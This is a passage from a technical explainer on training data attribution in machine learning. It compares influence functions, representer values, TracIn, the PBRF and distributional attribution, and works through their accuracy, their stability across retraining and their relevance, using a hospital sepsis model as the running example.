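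Training data also affect explanations that depend only on the model, though only by changing the model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) looks for the training examples that shaped an explanation, such as an outlier or a malicious record. Someone who tampers with the training data can therefore alter an explanation that doesn't refer to the data.

### Models that contain their examples

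A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and uses them for every prediction, so its training set is part of the model, whereas the argument treats the two as separate. Suppose that, of the three former patients closest to the woman, two had sepsis and one did not. The model puts her risk at two thirds, and a list of those three patients with their outcomes shows the whole calculation. An explanation that depends only on the model and the input can therefore cite training examples here.

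Even so, the list does not give leave-one-out effects. If the hospital deletes one of the two neighbours who had sepsis, the fourth-closest patient joins the list. If that patient also had sepsis, the prediction stays at two thirds, so the deleted neighbour had a leave-one-out effect of zero despite supplying half of the evidence for sepsis.

Kernel methods use a weighted sum instead of a count. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. According to the representer theorem, training such a model with a suitable penalty on its size gives predictions of the form

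f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and training sets each weight αᵢ. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity fades with distance along a bell curve. Two different sets of points with non-zero weights then never give the same function, so the finished function determines which examples it consists of.

With a linear kernel, where k(x, x′) is the product of the two inputs, the sum reduces to a few parameters, so nobody needs to keep the examples. If we again fit the line f(x) = θx to the training points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (5, 1.2), but add a penalty of ⅔θ² to the average squared loss, the best fit is θ = 0.5. The weights are 0.75, 1.5 and −0.65, and for the query x = 3 the three examples contribute 2.25, 9 and −9.75. These add up to the model's prediction, 1.5. But the finished model is only the number 0.5, and countless other training sets give the same number with different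 contributions. The objection from the two training sets therefore applies here as it did to the mean.

The contributions divide up the prediction this model made and don't show what another model would predict. The outlier contributes −9.75, but retraining without it raises the prediction by only 3.24, to 4.74. The new line fits the other two points better, and their contributions shrink to 0.95 and 3.79.

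### Representer points in neural networks

Neural networks have no such kernel formula, but their last layer is usually linear. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, used this to carry the decomposition over. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies these by a weight matrix W to give each class a score. Suppose the loss includes a penalty λ‖W‖² and training has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Setting the gradient for W to zero gives

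(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ + 2λW = 0,

where gᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its class scores. Solving for W and multiplying by the query's features gives

Wφ(q) = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(q), with αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn).

Each term is the representer value of one training example. It is large when the example's last-layer features resemble the query's and the network has not fitted the example perfectly. A positive value raises a class's score and a negative value lowers it.

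The negative values can be informative. Yeh and colleagues studied a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12. These images showed antelopes with larger animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". The network had apparently learned to lower the antelope score for small antelopes beside something large, and changing the labels could fix this.

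The decomposition is exact for the last layer, but representer values do not show how the training set shaped the features that earlier layers compute. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) makes the same point when comparing them with influence functions, which can use the whole network. Because the last layer is a linear model, other examples with different contributions could also have produced the same weights.

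The theorem requires a penalty on the last layer, but an existing network may have been trained without one. Yeh and colleagues therefore fit a new last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the old network's outputs. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the new layer's outputs and their reconstruction from representer values had a correlation of almost 1. This version uses only a set of images and the old network's outputs on them, not the training labels, so it would also work on images that weren't used in training. The values then describe how the network's scores for a query relate to its scores for other inputs. They describe its training only to the extent that its outputs still reflect the labels it learned from.

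### Sensitivity to further training

An analyst who has only the final parameters can't go back and leave an example out. Wei and colleagues therefore replace the question of how much an example contributed to the model with the question of how sensitive the finished model is to it. To measure this, they start from the final parameters θ̂ and train a little longer, once on the full training set D and once on the set without example i, D₋ᵢ. The score is the difference in the output g for the query:

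aᵢ = E[g(q, θ̂ + Δθ(D₋ᵢ)) − g(q, θ̂ + Δθ(D))].

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters during the extra training, and E is an average over random choices such as the order of the examples. The subtraction removes the change that longer training would have caused anyway. If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, further training and retraining from scratch end at the same parameters. With the 10 removed and a step size of 0.5, further training moves the single-number model from 4 to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, approaching 2.

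Wei and colleagues show that several existing methods approximate this quantity. Grad-Dot, the simplest, multiplies the query's gradient by the example's gradient at the final parameters. This makes it TracIn with only the last checkpoint. Influence functions also take account of curvature. A quadratic loss shows why the amount of further training should matter. If removing an example pushes the parameters with a constant force F along a direction of curvature h, then after t steps of size η they have moved by

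F · [1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ] / h.

After one step, the distance moved along a direction is ηF regardless of its curvature h, as Grad-Dot assumes. After many steps, it approaches F/h, as influence functions assume. With η = 0.5 and the same F, two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.1 move equally far in the first step, but after a hundred steps the flatter one has moved almost ten times as far. Grad-Dot should therefore be accurate at first and get worse as training continues, while influence functions should improve.

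Wei and colleagues used small multilayer perceptrons on four tabular datasets (concrete strength, the energy efficiency of buildings, credit risk and income), a ResNet-9 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and a pre-trained BERT language model on film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. They left out 100 training examples one at a time on each tabular dataset, and 50 on each of the other two, and repeated each further training with 100 random seeds. To correct for the longer training in their main results, they subtracted the average over all the leave-one-out runs, because subtracting the full-data run left too much noise on some datasets. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which compares the signs and relative sizes of two lists of scores but ignores their overall scale.

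On the tabular data, Grad-Dot agreed well with further training at first, but this agreement then decayed. The influence functions that solve for the curvature most directly held steady or improved, but never agreed as closely as the first-order methods did at their best. The quadratic calculation predicts the decay but not this shortfall, which surprised Wei and colleagues. Agreement was much lower for every method on images and text. In the text data, nearly all the true sensitivities were close to zero, with one or two large exceptions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations for images and text may not resemble further training at all.

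Wei and colleagues also compared the same methods with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on the concrete and energy data, and found almost no correlation. A hospital that buys a finished network and runs one of these methods therefore has little reason to believe that the scores predict what retraining would do. If its data are tabular, the hospital may have some reason to believe that the scores predict the effect of a little more training. Wei and colleagues leave open how much more training is the right amount, and different amounts can give different rankings.

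### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) proposes that influence scores in neural networks are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. Researchers already knew that the scores matched retraining poorly, and many had concluded that influence functions were unreliable in neural networks. The paper breaks the difference between an influence estimate and the result of retraining from scratch into five parts.

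The warm-start gap arises because a neural network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. Retraining starts from fresh initial parameters, but the influence formula uses only the loss near the trained ones. Suppose a linear model has a weight for a rare implant that only one former patient had. Training starts this weight at zero and raises it to 3 to fit that patient perfectly. If the hospital deletes the record and retrains from zero, the weight stays at zero. If it instead continues from the trained model, the weight stays at 3, because no other record affects it. The two models would then give the next patient with the implant very different predictions. The influence formula agrees with continued training that deleting the record has zero effect, since the gradient of a perfectly fitted record is zero.

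The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the estimate near the trained parameters θˢ, whereas retraining has no such restraint.

The non-convergence gap arises when developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose a model is learning the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training stops at 3.5. Deleting the 3 and training to the end takes the model to 4.33, a rise of 0.83. Training to the end with all four values would have taken it to 4, so 0.5 of the rise is due to the longer training and only 0.33 to the missing value. Bae and colleagues count this part of the mismatch in favour of influence functions, because anyone who wants to know the effect of the example doesn't want the effect of longer training mixed in.

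The other two parts are errors in the usual sense. Linearization error comes from approximating a curved effect with a straight line, as in the understated score of the 10. Solver error comes from the approximate methods used to multiply by the inverse curvature matrix.

The first three parts can be built into the definition of the target. The result is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, which for the removal of example z gives the parameters that minimize

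(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, which pushes the model to unlearn that example. The last term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near θˢ. In the first term, Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs on example i, which for output y and old output yˢ is

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This term measures how far the loss at y lies above the loss's tangent line at yˢ. For the loss ½(y − t)², it equals ½(y − yˢ)². The term therefore penalizes changes to the old model's predictions, whether or not those predictions were correct. If no example is removed, the objective's minimum is at θˢ even if training stopped early, so finishing the training would not lower the objective.

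For the set 1, 2, 3, 10 and λ = 0.5, removing the 10 gives a PBRF of 2.8, a damped influence estimate of 3.0 and a retrained model of 2. The influence estimate predicts retraining poorly but is much closer to the PBRF, and the remaining difference of 0.2 is linearization error.

Bae and colleagues tested this on several models by deleting 20 random training examples from each, one at a time. In logistic regression with a penalty, all five parts were close to zero, so influence functions predicted the results of retraining accurately. In neural networks, the first three parts dominated. For a perceptron trained on images of clothing, those three averaged 2.97, 0.39 and 0.41, measured as distances between network outputs, while the linearization and solver errors together totaled less than 0.01. In a small language model, the linearization and solver errors were larger, at about 5.0 and 3.3,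 but the warm-start and non-convergence gaps were both close to 60.

The next table gives the Spearman correlation between the change in test loss that influence functions estimate and the change under each definition of removal, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
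| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations based on twenty deletions are noisy, and the 0.52 for LeNet is unimpressive. Still, the difference between the first and last columns is hard to attribute to chance.

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF is an unusual objective, chosen to be close to influence functions, and prefer further training because it uses the ordinary loss. The objection is fair, because a correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF shows that a program has estimated the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is useful. Bae and colleagues give separate evidence that it is. They assigned random labels to 10 per cent of a set of handwritten digits and ranked all the examples by the PBRF's estimate of each one's effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20 per cent of the ranking found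 more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Influence functions also did much better than checking at random. This supports using influence functions to clean data, where a rough ranking is enough, but doesn't test them as explanations of single decisions.

The PBRF has since become a common reference point. Grosse and colleagues used it as the target for their influence scores on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents it as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, which holds for an infinitely small change in an example's weight but not for a full deletion. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the removal of whole groups, evaluates its estimates against the PBRF instead of against retrained models. A low error against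 the PBRF is no evidence about retraining, so readers need to check which reference a paper uses.

### What a user may conclude from a score

If the sepsis model is a logistic regression trained to the minimum of its penalized loss, the doctor can take the on-screen description of Patient A's score almost literally. The score still doesn't show which of the woman's measurements raised her risk.

If the model is a neural network and the score comes from an influence function, the screen's wording is wrong. The score supports only the claim that the woman's risk would fall by about 0.6 points if the present model were pushed to unlearn Patient A while its parameters and other predictions were kept near their present values. It does not support the claim that a model trained without Patient A would have given 70.4 per cent. A Grad-Dot score supports at most a claim about the next few steps of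 training, and a representer value supports a claim about how much Patient A contributes to the last layer's output.

These scores don't show that the network retrieved Patient A's record when it assessed the woman, as a nearest-neighbour model would have done. A doctor who treats the three names as precedents the model used misunderstands how it works. A developer can still use the same list to decide which records to check for errors.

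## Accuracy and stability when the model is trained again

Retraining the sepsis model without Patient A's record tests the accuracy of Patient A's score, and retraining it on all the records with a new random seed tests the score's stability. Researchers first studied accuracy, and soon found that training runs could differ so much that accuracy was hard to measure.

### Accuracy in small and large networks

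Koh and Liang had shown that influence functions could predict the effect of retraining for one image network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how well this works more generally. They started with the Iris data, which give four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. A network for so little data is small enough that its Hessian can be computed exactly, which rules out errors from the usual approximations. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and deleted influential training flowers one at a time. After each deletion, they continued training from the existing parameters and recorded the change in the test flower's loss.

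The influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the measured changes when the model was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the scores were also less accurate for networks with many layers. Weight decay probably helps because it adds curvature in every direction, so no direction is flat enough for the formula to predict a huge parameter change. Damping adds curvature only to the formula, whereas weight decay also keeps the retrained model's parameters small.

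The next table gives the same correlation for image networks, ordered from smallest to deepest. Each value comes from one query and its 40 most influential training images.

| Network | Handwritten digits, with weight decay | Handwritten digits, without | CIFAR-10 photographs, with weight decay | CIFAR-10 photographs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
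| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy fell with depth on both datasets when training included weight decay. But three of the five networks for photographs did better without it, so weight decay doesn't always help. Accuracy also varied widely between queries. For ResNet-50 on photographs, the correlation with retraining was 0.36 for the query with the highest loss and 0.09 for a query with a median loss. In the small digit network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. That network's scores were accurate only for the most influential training images and correlated poorly with retraining for images ranked lower. Because accuracy varies between queries, a hospital that checks the list for one patient can't assume that the next patient's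 list is equally accurate.

Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, with a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters. They chose two queries at random, removed each query's 50 most influential photographs one at a time, and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. The correlations were below 0.15. They then trained the original network for two more epochs without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other.

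The effect of one photograph among 1.2 million would have to be extremely large to be noticeable beside a change of 0.679. The measurements that the influence scores were supposed to match were therefore mostly noise, so the ImageNet result doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

### A dispute about the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each width and depth. They found that neither had a significant effect on the accuracy of the influence estimates, and suggest that the earlier result reflects a lack of statistical testing. Weight decay did improve the estimates. However, they retrained only the network's last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. This may have hidden an effect of depth, because with the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a linear classifier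 whose loss has no separate local minima, and influence functions work best under those conditions.

The two teams agree that influence functions match retraining poorly on larger networks. When Epifano and colleagues trained three networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten repeats each, the correlation with retraining was significant only for a small network on digits, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. The teams disagree about whether flaws in the influence functions or in the tests explain the poor match.

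One of their objections is that the Spearman correlation compares only ranks, so it can miss large differences in how accurate the estimates are. They show two networks that both score about 0.85. In the Iris network, the estimated changes match the real ones apart from scale, but in the digit network they differ considerably. This matters to anyone who reads "0.6 points" on a screen and takes the number literally.

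They also object to continuing from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. After a deletion, the query's loss settled smoothly in the Iris network but fluctuated in the digit network, which suggests that the digit network had left the minimum where training had ended. Basu and colleagues had found similar results with the two procedures, but later experiments by Bae and colleagues gave very different correlations for them. The objection therefore seems sound for larger networks.

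Epifano and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that influence-function explanations are inaccurate, because the validation is flawed. But flawed validation also can't provide evidence that the explanations are accurate, and a hospital needs that evidence before it shows influence scores to doctors.

### The same predictions from different examples

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured stability directly. They trained small convolutional networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images and 200 test images. For every test image, they scored all the training images under two networks that differed in only one respect: the initial parameters, the order of the training data, or the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update).

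The first three columns of figures below give the average Spearman correlation between the two lists of scores. The last column gives the overlap between the top tenths of the two lists when the networks had different initial parameters. Grad-Cos is Grad-Dot with both gradients scaled to the same length.

| Method | Different initial parameters | Different data order | Different batch size | Top tenth in common |
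|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Representer values | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 59% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 55% |

Each network classified at least 95 per cent of the test images correctly, so any two networks agreed on at least 90 per cent of their predictions. However, when measured by leave-one-out retraining, the training images that most influenced those predictions were almost unrelated between networks. Only about 19 of the 100 most influential images for one network were also in the top 100 for another, compared with 10 expected by chance.

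K and Søgaard computed these leave-one-out scores by removing each image in turn and retraining from the same initial parameters, rather than by using a formula. Each score was therefore accurate for its own network, but the scores were useless as a guide to a network with different initial parameters.

Averaging scores over several networks made most of the methods more stable. K and Søgaard trained two groups of 20 networks, averaged the scores within each group and compared the averages. The correlation rose from 0.75 for pairs of single networks to 0.94 for the group averages with TracIn, and from 0.94 to almost 1 with representer values. It rose only from 0.05 to 0.13 with leave-one-out retraining and stayed near zero with influence functions.

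A method can be stable because it measures something that hardly varies, even if that quantity isn't useful. K and Søgaard tested this by adding a small mark to some training images, giving them the wrong label, and checking whether the scores could be used to trace the resulting errors back to those images. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters, the averaged representer values had a stability of 0.94 but failed to identify the altered images, while TracIn and Grad-Cos identified them.

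K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a poor gold standard. This is true of a single retraining, but an average over many runs is still well defined. The next calculation shows why 20 runs may be far too few to measure it.

### How many retrainings reveal an effect

Suppose that removing a record shifts an output by 0.02 on average, and that changing the random seed spreads the output with a standard deviation of 0.1. A hospital trains m models with the record and m without it, all with different seeds, and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical error, is

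0.1 × √(2/m).

With one model of each kind, the standard error is 0.14, seven times the effect. If the spread follows a bell curve, the comparison gets the direction of the effect wrong 44 per cent of the time. With 50 models of each kind, the standard error is 0.02, as large as the effect. It drops to 0.01 only with 200 models of each kind. The effect then equals two standard errors, a common minimum for calling a difference real.

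This means 400 training runs for a single record. The hospital can reuse the 200 models trained with the record for every other record, but each further record needs 200 new models trained without it. Covering all 40,000 records would therefore take about eight million models. Even 200 models of each kind is optimistic, because the measured difference also varies by chance and would reach two standard errors in only about half of such experiments. Raising that share to four in five would take nearly 400 models of each kind.

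In general, for an effect δ and a spread σ, the number needed on each side is

m = 8 (σ/δ)².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of models needed. If new seeds spread the woman's predicted risk with a standard deviation of 3 points, Patient A's effect of 0.6 points has the same ratio to the spread as 0.02 has to 0.1, so detecting it takes 200 models trained with Patient A and 200 without. Patient C's effect of 0.4 points takes 450 of each. To confirm that Patient A belongs above Patient B, the hospital has to detect a difference of 0.1 points between models without A and models without B, which takes 7,200 of each. The order of the names on the screen is therefore much less certain than the presence of any one of them.

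Using the same seeds for the models trained with and without the record can reduce the number of training runs needed. If the outputs of the two models in each pair tend to be high or low together, part of the noise cancels when the hospital subtracts one from the other. With a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, 20 pairs are enough instead of 200. But deleting a record can change how training proceeds, leaving the paired models with little in common. The near-zero correlations for leave-one-out retraining show that an effect measured with one seed doesn't carry over to another just because the paired models share initial parameters.

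Noise also makes good attribution methods look bad. Suppose a method knows the average effect of every record exactly, and that these effects vary between records with a standard deviation of 0.02. A tester who retrains once without each record measures the effects with noise of 0.1. The correlation between the method's perfect scores and the measurements is then only

0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.20.

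If the tester retrains the model 200 times without each record and averages the results, the same scores reach a correlation of 0.94. A correlation as low as the one for ImageNet could therefore come from either a poor method or a perfect one.

### Few scores stand out from the noise

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats an attribution score as a random variable with an average and a spread. Retraining can produce a different model each time, whether on the full dataset or with one example removed. The score is the difference in the query's loss between a model trained with the example and a model trained without it, so it varies with the models drawn.

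They trained small networks on 150 handwritten digits of three kinds, with 900 queries, and on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 500 queries. This gave 135,000 and 250,000 pairs of a training example and a query. For the full dataset and for each deletion, they trained with ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models in each case. They then tested whether the average score of each pair differed from zero. The test gives a p-value, the probability of an average at least that far from zero if the example had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

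When the seeds changed the initial parameters, the mean p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs. Influence functions and Grad-Dot gave similar figures. Pairs with a clear effect were rare in the experiments with small networks.

These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. In a well-calibrated test, examples without any effect give p-values that average about 0.5, so averages well above this suggest that the test overstates the noise. When the initial parameters were fixed and only the composition of the batches varied, the mean p-value on the digits fell to 0.025, and almost every training image had a consistent effect on every query. Fixing the initial parameters helped much less on the photographs, for which Nguyen and colleagues report a mean p-value of 0.487 in one table and 0.623 in another.

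A developer who always starts from the same initial parameters can get stable scores for an easy task. But those scores describe training runs from that one starting point, which the developer has no particular reason to prefer to any other.

Larger models were noisier. A vision transformer, a much larger image network, had a mean p-value of 0.786 on the digits even with a fixed starting point, and practically no pair showed a reliable effect. When the researchers trained the small network on all 60,000 digits in the standard collection, the mean p-value across a sample of 1,000 pairs was 0.761. They attribute this to the size of the dataset, in which one image has a tiny effect. The hospital's archive of 40,000 records is of similar size.

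Grad-Cos was an exception, with a mean p-value of 0.003 on the digits when the initial parameters varied. Nguyen and colleagues interpreted this as overconfidence, since the actual effect of removing an image varied much more between runs. A doctor would see the same patients listed after every retraining and might well trust the list more as a result, even though retraining without those patients would not have such a consistent effect.

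The researchers also compared each method's average scores with the average effects of retraining, and found no correlation for influence functions, Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement noise, because the average over 50 models is still noisy when effects are small. When they looked only at pairs with a significant leave-one-out effect, the correlation was higher but still weak. The scores agreed better with the effect of one additional training step on the example. Wei and colleagues later found the same contrast between retraining from scratch and a little further training.

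The spread of the scores was more informative than their average. For influence functions and Grad-Dot, when a pair's scores varied a lot between models, the effects of retraining tended to vary too. This suggests a check that takes fairly little compute and doesn't require training any model without Patient A. The hospital can train ten models on the full archive, compute Patient A's score in each and leave the name off the screen if the scores vary a lot. The check removes names that would probably change with the seed, but it can't show that the remaining scores are accurate.

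Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for pairs with little noise. For the sepsis screen, this would mean that many alerts come with no former patients listed.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional training data attribution, which aims to predict the distribution of outputs over training runs and counts an example as influential if removing it changes that distribution. They propose several measures of the change. Mean influence, which earlier work usually estimated, compares the averages, and another measure compares the variances. Wasserstein influence measures how far the outcomes in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other.

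Suppose every model trained with a patient's record predicts a risk of 70 per cent for the woman. Without the record, half the models predict 60 per cent and half predict 80. The mean influence is zero, because both averages are 70, so a list based on averages would omit this patient. But removing the record raises the variance from 0 to 100, and the Wasserstein distance is 10 points, since every outcome has to move by 10. A developer would want to know that the record kept the training runs in agreement before deleting it.

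Mlodozeniec and colleagues show a similar case in a regression with one input. One example had the largest effect on the average prediction, but removing a different example changed the distribution most. Removing that second example moved the average only modestly but made the models' predictions far more uncertain. On handwritten digits, they used the method to choose training images whose removal should reduce the variation between runs, and the variation did fall when they retrained without those images.

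Retraining many times without each example would take too much computation, so the method predicts the distribution of models trained without an example from models trained with it. A developer trains several models on the full dataset, estimates how leaving out the example would have changed each model's parameters, and applies that change. Either unrolled differentiation or the influence formula can provide the estimate, and the formula doesn't require a loss with a single minimum when used this way.

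The reason is visible in how the shift builds up during training. Write dₜ for the estimated shift of the parameters after t steps. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, it changes at each step according to

dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) dₜ + (η/n) ∇L(z, θₜ).

The last term is the push that example z gives to the parameters at this step, with its sign reversed because the example is now missing. The factor in front of dₜ carries the earlier shift forward. If training settles at a minimum, the shift eventually stops changing. Setting dₜ₊₁ equal to dₜ gives H d = (1/n) ∇L(z, θ̂), and solving for d gives

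d = (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

which is the influence formula. For the number 10 in the set 1, 2, 3, 10, with the model at its minimum of 4 and η = 0.5, the successive shifts are −0.75, −1.13 and −1.31, heading for the influence estimate of −1.5.

This argument does not require a unique minimum. Each training run can end in a different valley of the loss, and the formula estimates the shift within that valley. The proof by Mlodozeniec and colleagues covers training on random batches but needs other assumptions, such as a suitably declining learning rate and fast enough convergence. Where the minimum is flat in some directions, the formula omits any shift along them. In an experiment on concrete strength, the omitted part was negligible, and late in training the influence estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 with unrolled differentiation.

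A second derivation ignores the path of training. It assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with lower loss are more probable. As this distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, the influence formula gives the best small shift for turning the distribution with a training example into the distribution without it.

Both derivations concern small shifts within a valley, so they can miss a change in which valley a run reaches. Suppose half of the runs predict a risk of 60 per cent and the other half predict 80 per cent. If deleting a record makes nine in ten runs predict 60 per cent, the average falls from 70 to 62 per cent. The formula would miss this fall because neither valley has moved.

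Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that a low correlation with one set of retrained models is to be expected and doesn't show that influence functions fail to predict the distribution. The calculation with the perfect method supports their claim that a low correlation is to be expected. Experiments would have to show whether influence functions predict the distribution well in large networks, and the paper's evidence comes mainly from small ones.

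The hospital, however, has deployed only one model. Suppose that models trained on its archive with different seeds put the woman's risk at 65 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the alert goes off at 70. The deployed model gives 71. If the predictions follow a bell curve, only about one training run in twenty would have produced an alert. Distributional attribution can identify the records responsible for the average of 65, but the other 6 points come from the seed and cannot be attributed to any former patients' records.

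The hospital could instead deploy the average of 25 models trained with different seeds. The standard deviation of this average is 0.6 points, so the prediction depends far less on chance. Attribution scores averaged over the same models would then describe the prediction the doctor sees, and they would be more stable because the deployed model is more stable. Training would take 25 times as much computation.

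### Errors that remain when the randomness is fixed

If noise were the only problem, removing it would make attribution accurate. Deng and colleagues provide evidence on this because they test the effect of skipping one example at one step while holding every random choice of the training run fixed, so their target hardly varies between measurements.

The errors of methods that follow the training run can be divided into three groups. Some arise because the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure, above all the optimizer. Others come from approximations within the formula, such as treating a curved effect as a straight line. The rest, which turned out to be small, come from the computer, for instance from rounding or from operations that graphics processors don't carry out in exactly the same way each time.

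The table shows the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects in models trained with AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates tested in each setting.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
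| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Even with the correct optimizer, the correlations of 0.205 and 0.090 are poor. Both came from training with a learning rate of 0.001, which is not unusual, since Epifano and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues also used it. Noise between training runs can't explain the low correlations, because every source of randomness was held fixed. Most of the remaining error came from the linear estimate of how far the parameters move.

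A hospital could choose a lower learning rate partly to make attribution more accurate, provided the model still predicts well. It could also identify which scores to distrust by using an error estimate from Deng and colleagues, which is computed from the original training run without retraining. The estimate's correlation with the actual size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. It covers only a single run, so a score with a low estimated error may still change when the model is trained again with a different random seed.

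### Scoring groups of examples

Removing many examples together gives a larger effect to measure. If ten records each shift an output by 0.02 in the same direction, removing all ten shifts it by about 0.2. With a spread of 0.1 between seeds, the formula for m then gives 2 models on each side, instead of 200 for a single record. Basu and colleagues therefore suggest using groups to get reliable measurements from very large models.

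Larger effects are harder to estimate without retraining because a linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes. In preliminary tests by Basu and colleagues, influence estimates for groups of training examples were accurate in a small network when the groups were small. For a ResNet-18 trained on digits, the estimates' correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.01 to 0.21, depending on group size.

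Larger effects should also be more stable. With one model of each kind, the standard error of 0.14 is seven times the effect of one record but smaller than the effect of ten. If the hospital groups its records by ward, site or year of admission, and the records in each group push the prediction the same way, the measured ranking of groups should change less from seed to seed than a ranking of single patients. Two attribution methods can still disagree, even if each gives the same ranking of groups after every retraining. Only removing a group and retraining can then show which method, if either, is accurate.

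A stable score for a ward could help an engineer find a faulty thermometer or a change in how staff record lactate, but a doctor can't use it to find an individual patient to compare with the woman being treated.

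## Whether the examples named bear on the decision

Patient C's score could be accurate and stable but still useless to the doctor. Attribution scores measure how much each training record affects the model's output, and the records with the largest effect are often unusual ones that have little in common with the query. Records that closely resemble the query can score near zero because there are so many of them.

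### The same outliers for many queries

An influence score multiplies the query's gradient by the parameter shift that removing a training example would cause. If the model fits an example badly, the example's gradient is large, and the shift is usually large too. A large shift changes the loss on almost every query, even unrelated ones. The clearest case is a mislabelled record, such as that of a former patient who had sepsis but whom a clerk coded as healthy.

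In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different images came up. The model gave those images' own labels an average probability of 0.17, so it had got most of them badly wrong. They also trained a network to guess the language of a surname and looked for the training examples behind its classification of "Vasyukov" as Russian. The top examples were Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, including "Bakai" and "Jugai". Such names may well have made the network more likely to answer "Russian", but they hardly explain its answer for Vasyukov.

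RelatIF, short for relative influence, looks for the example that affects the query most for a fixed amount of change to the whole model. Changing the weight of example z by ε moves the parameters by about ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖. If the parameters may move by at most δ, the largest permitted ε is δ divided by that norm. Multiplying by the influence and dropping δ, which is the same for every example, gives

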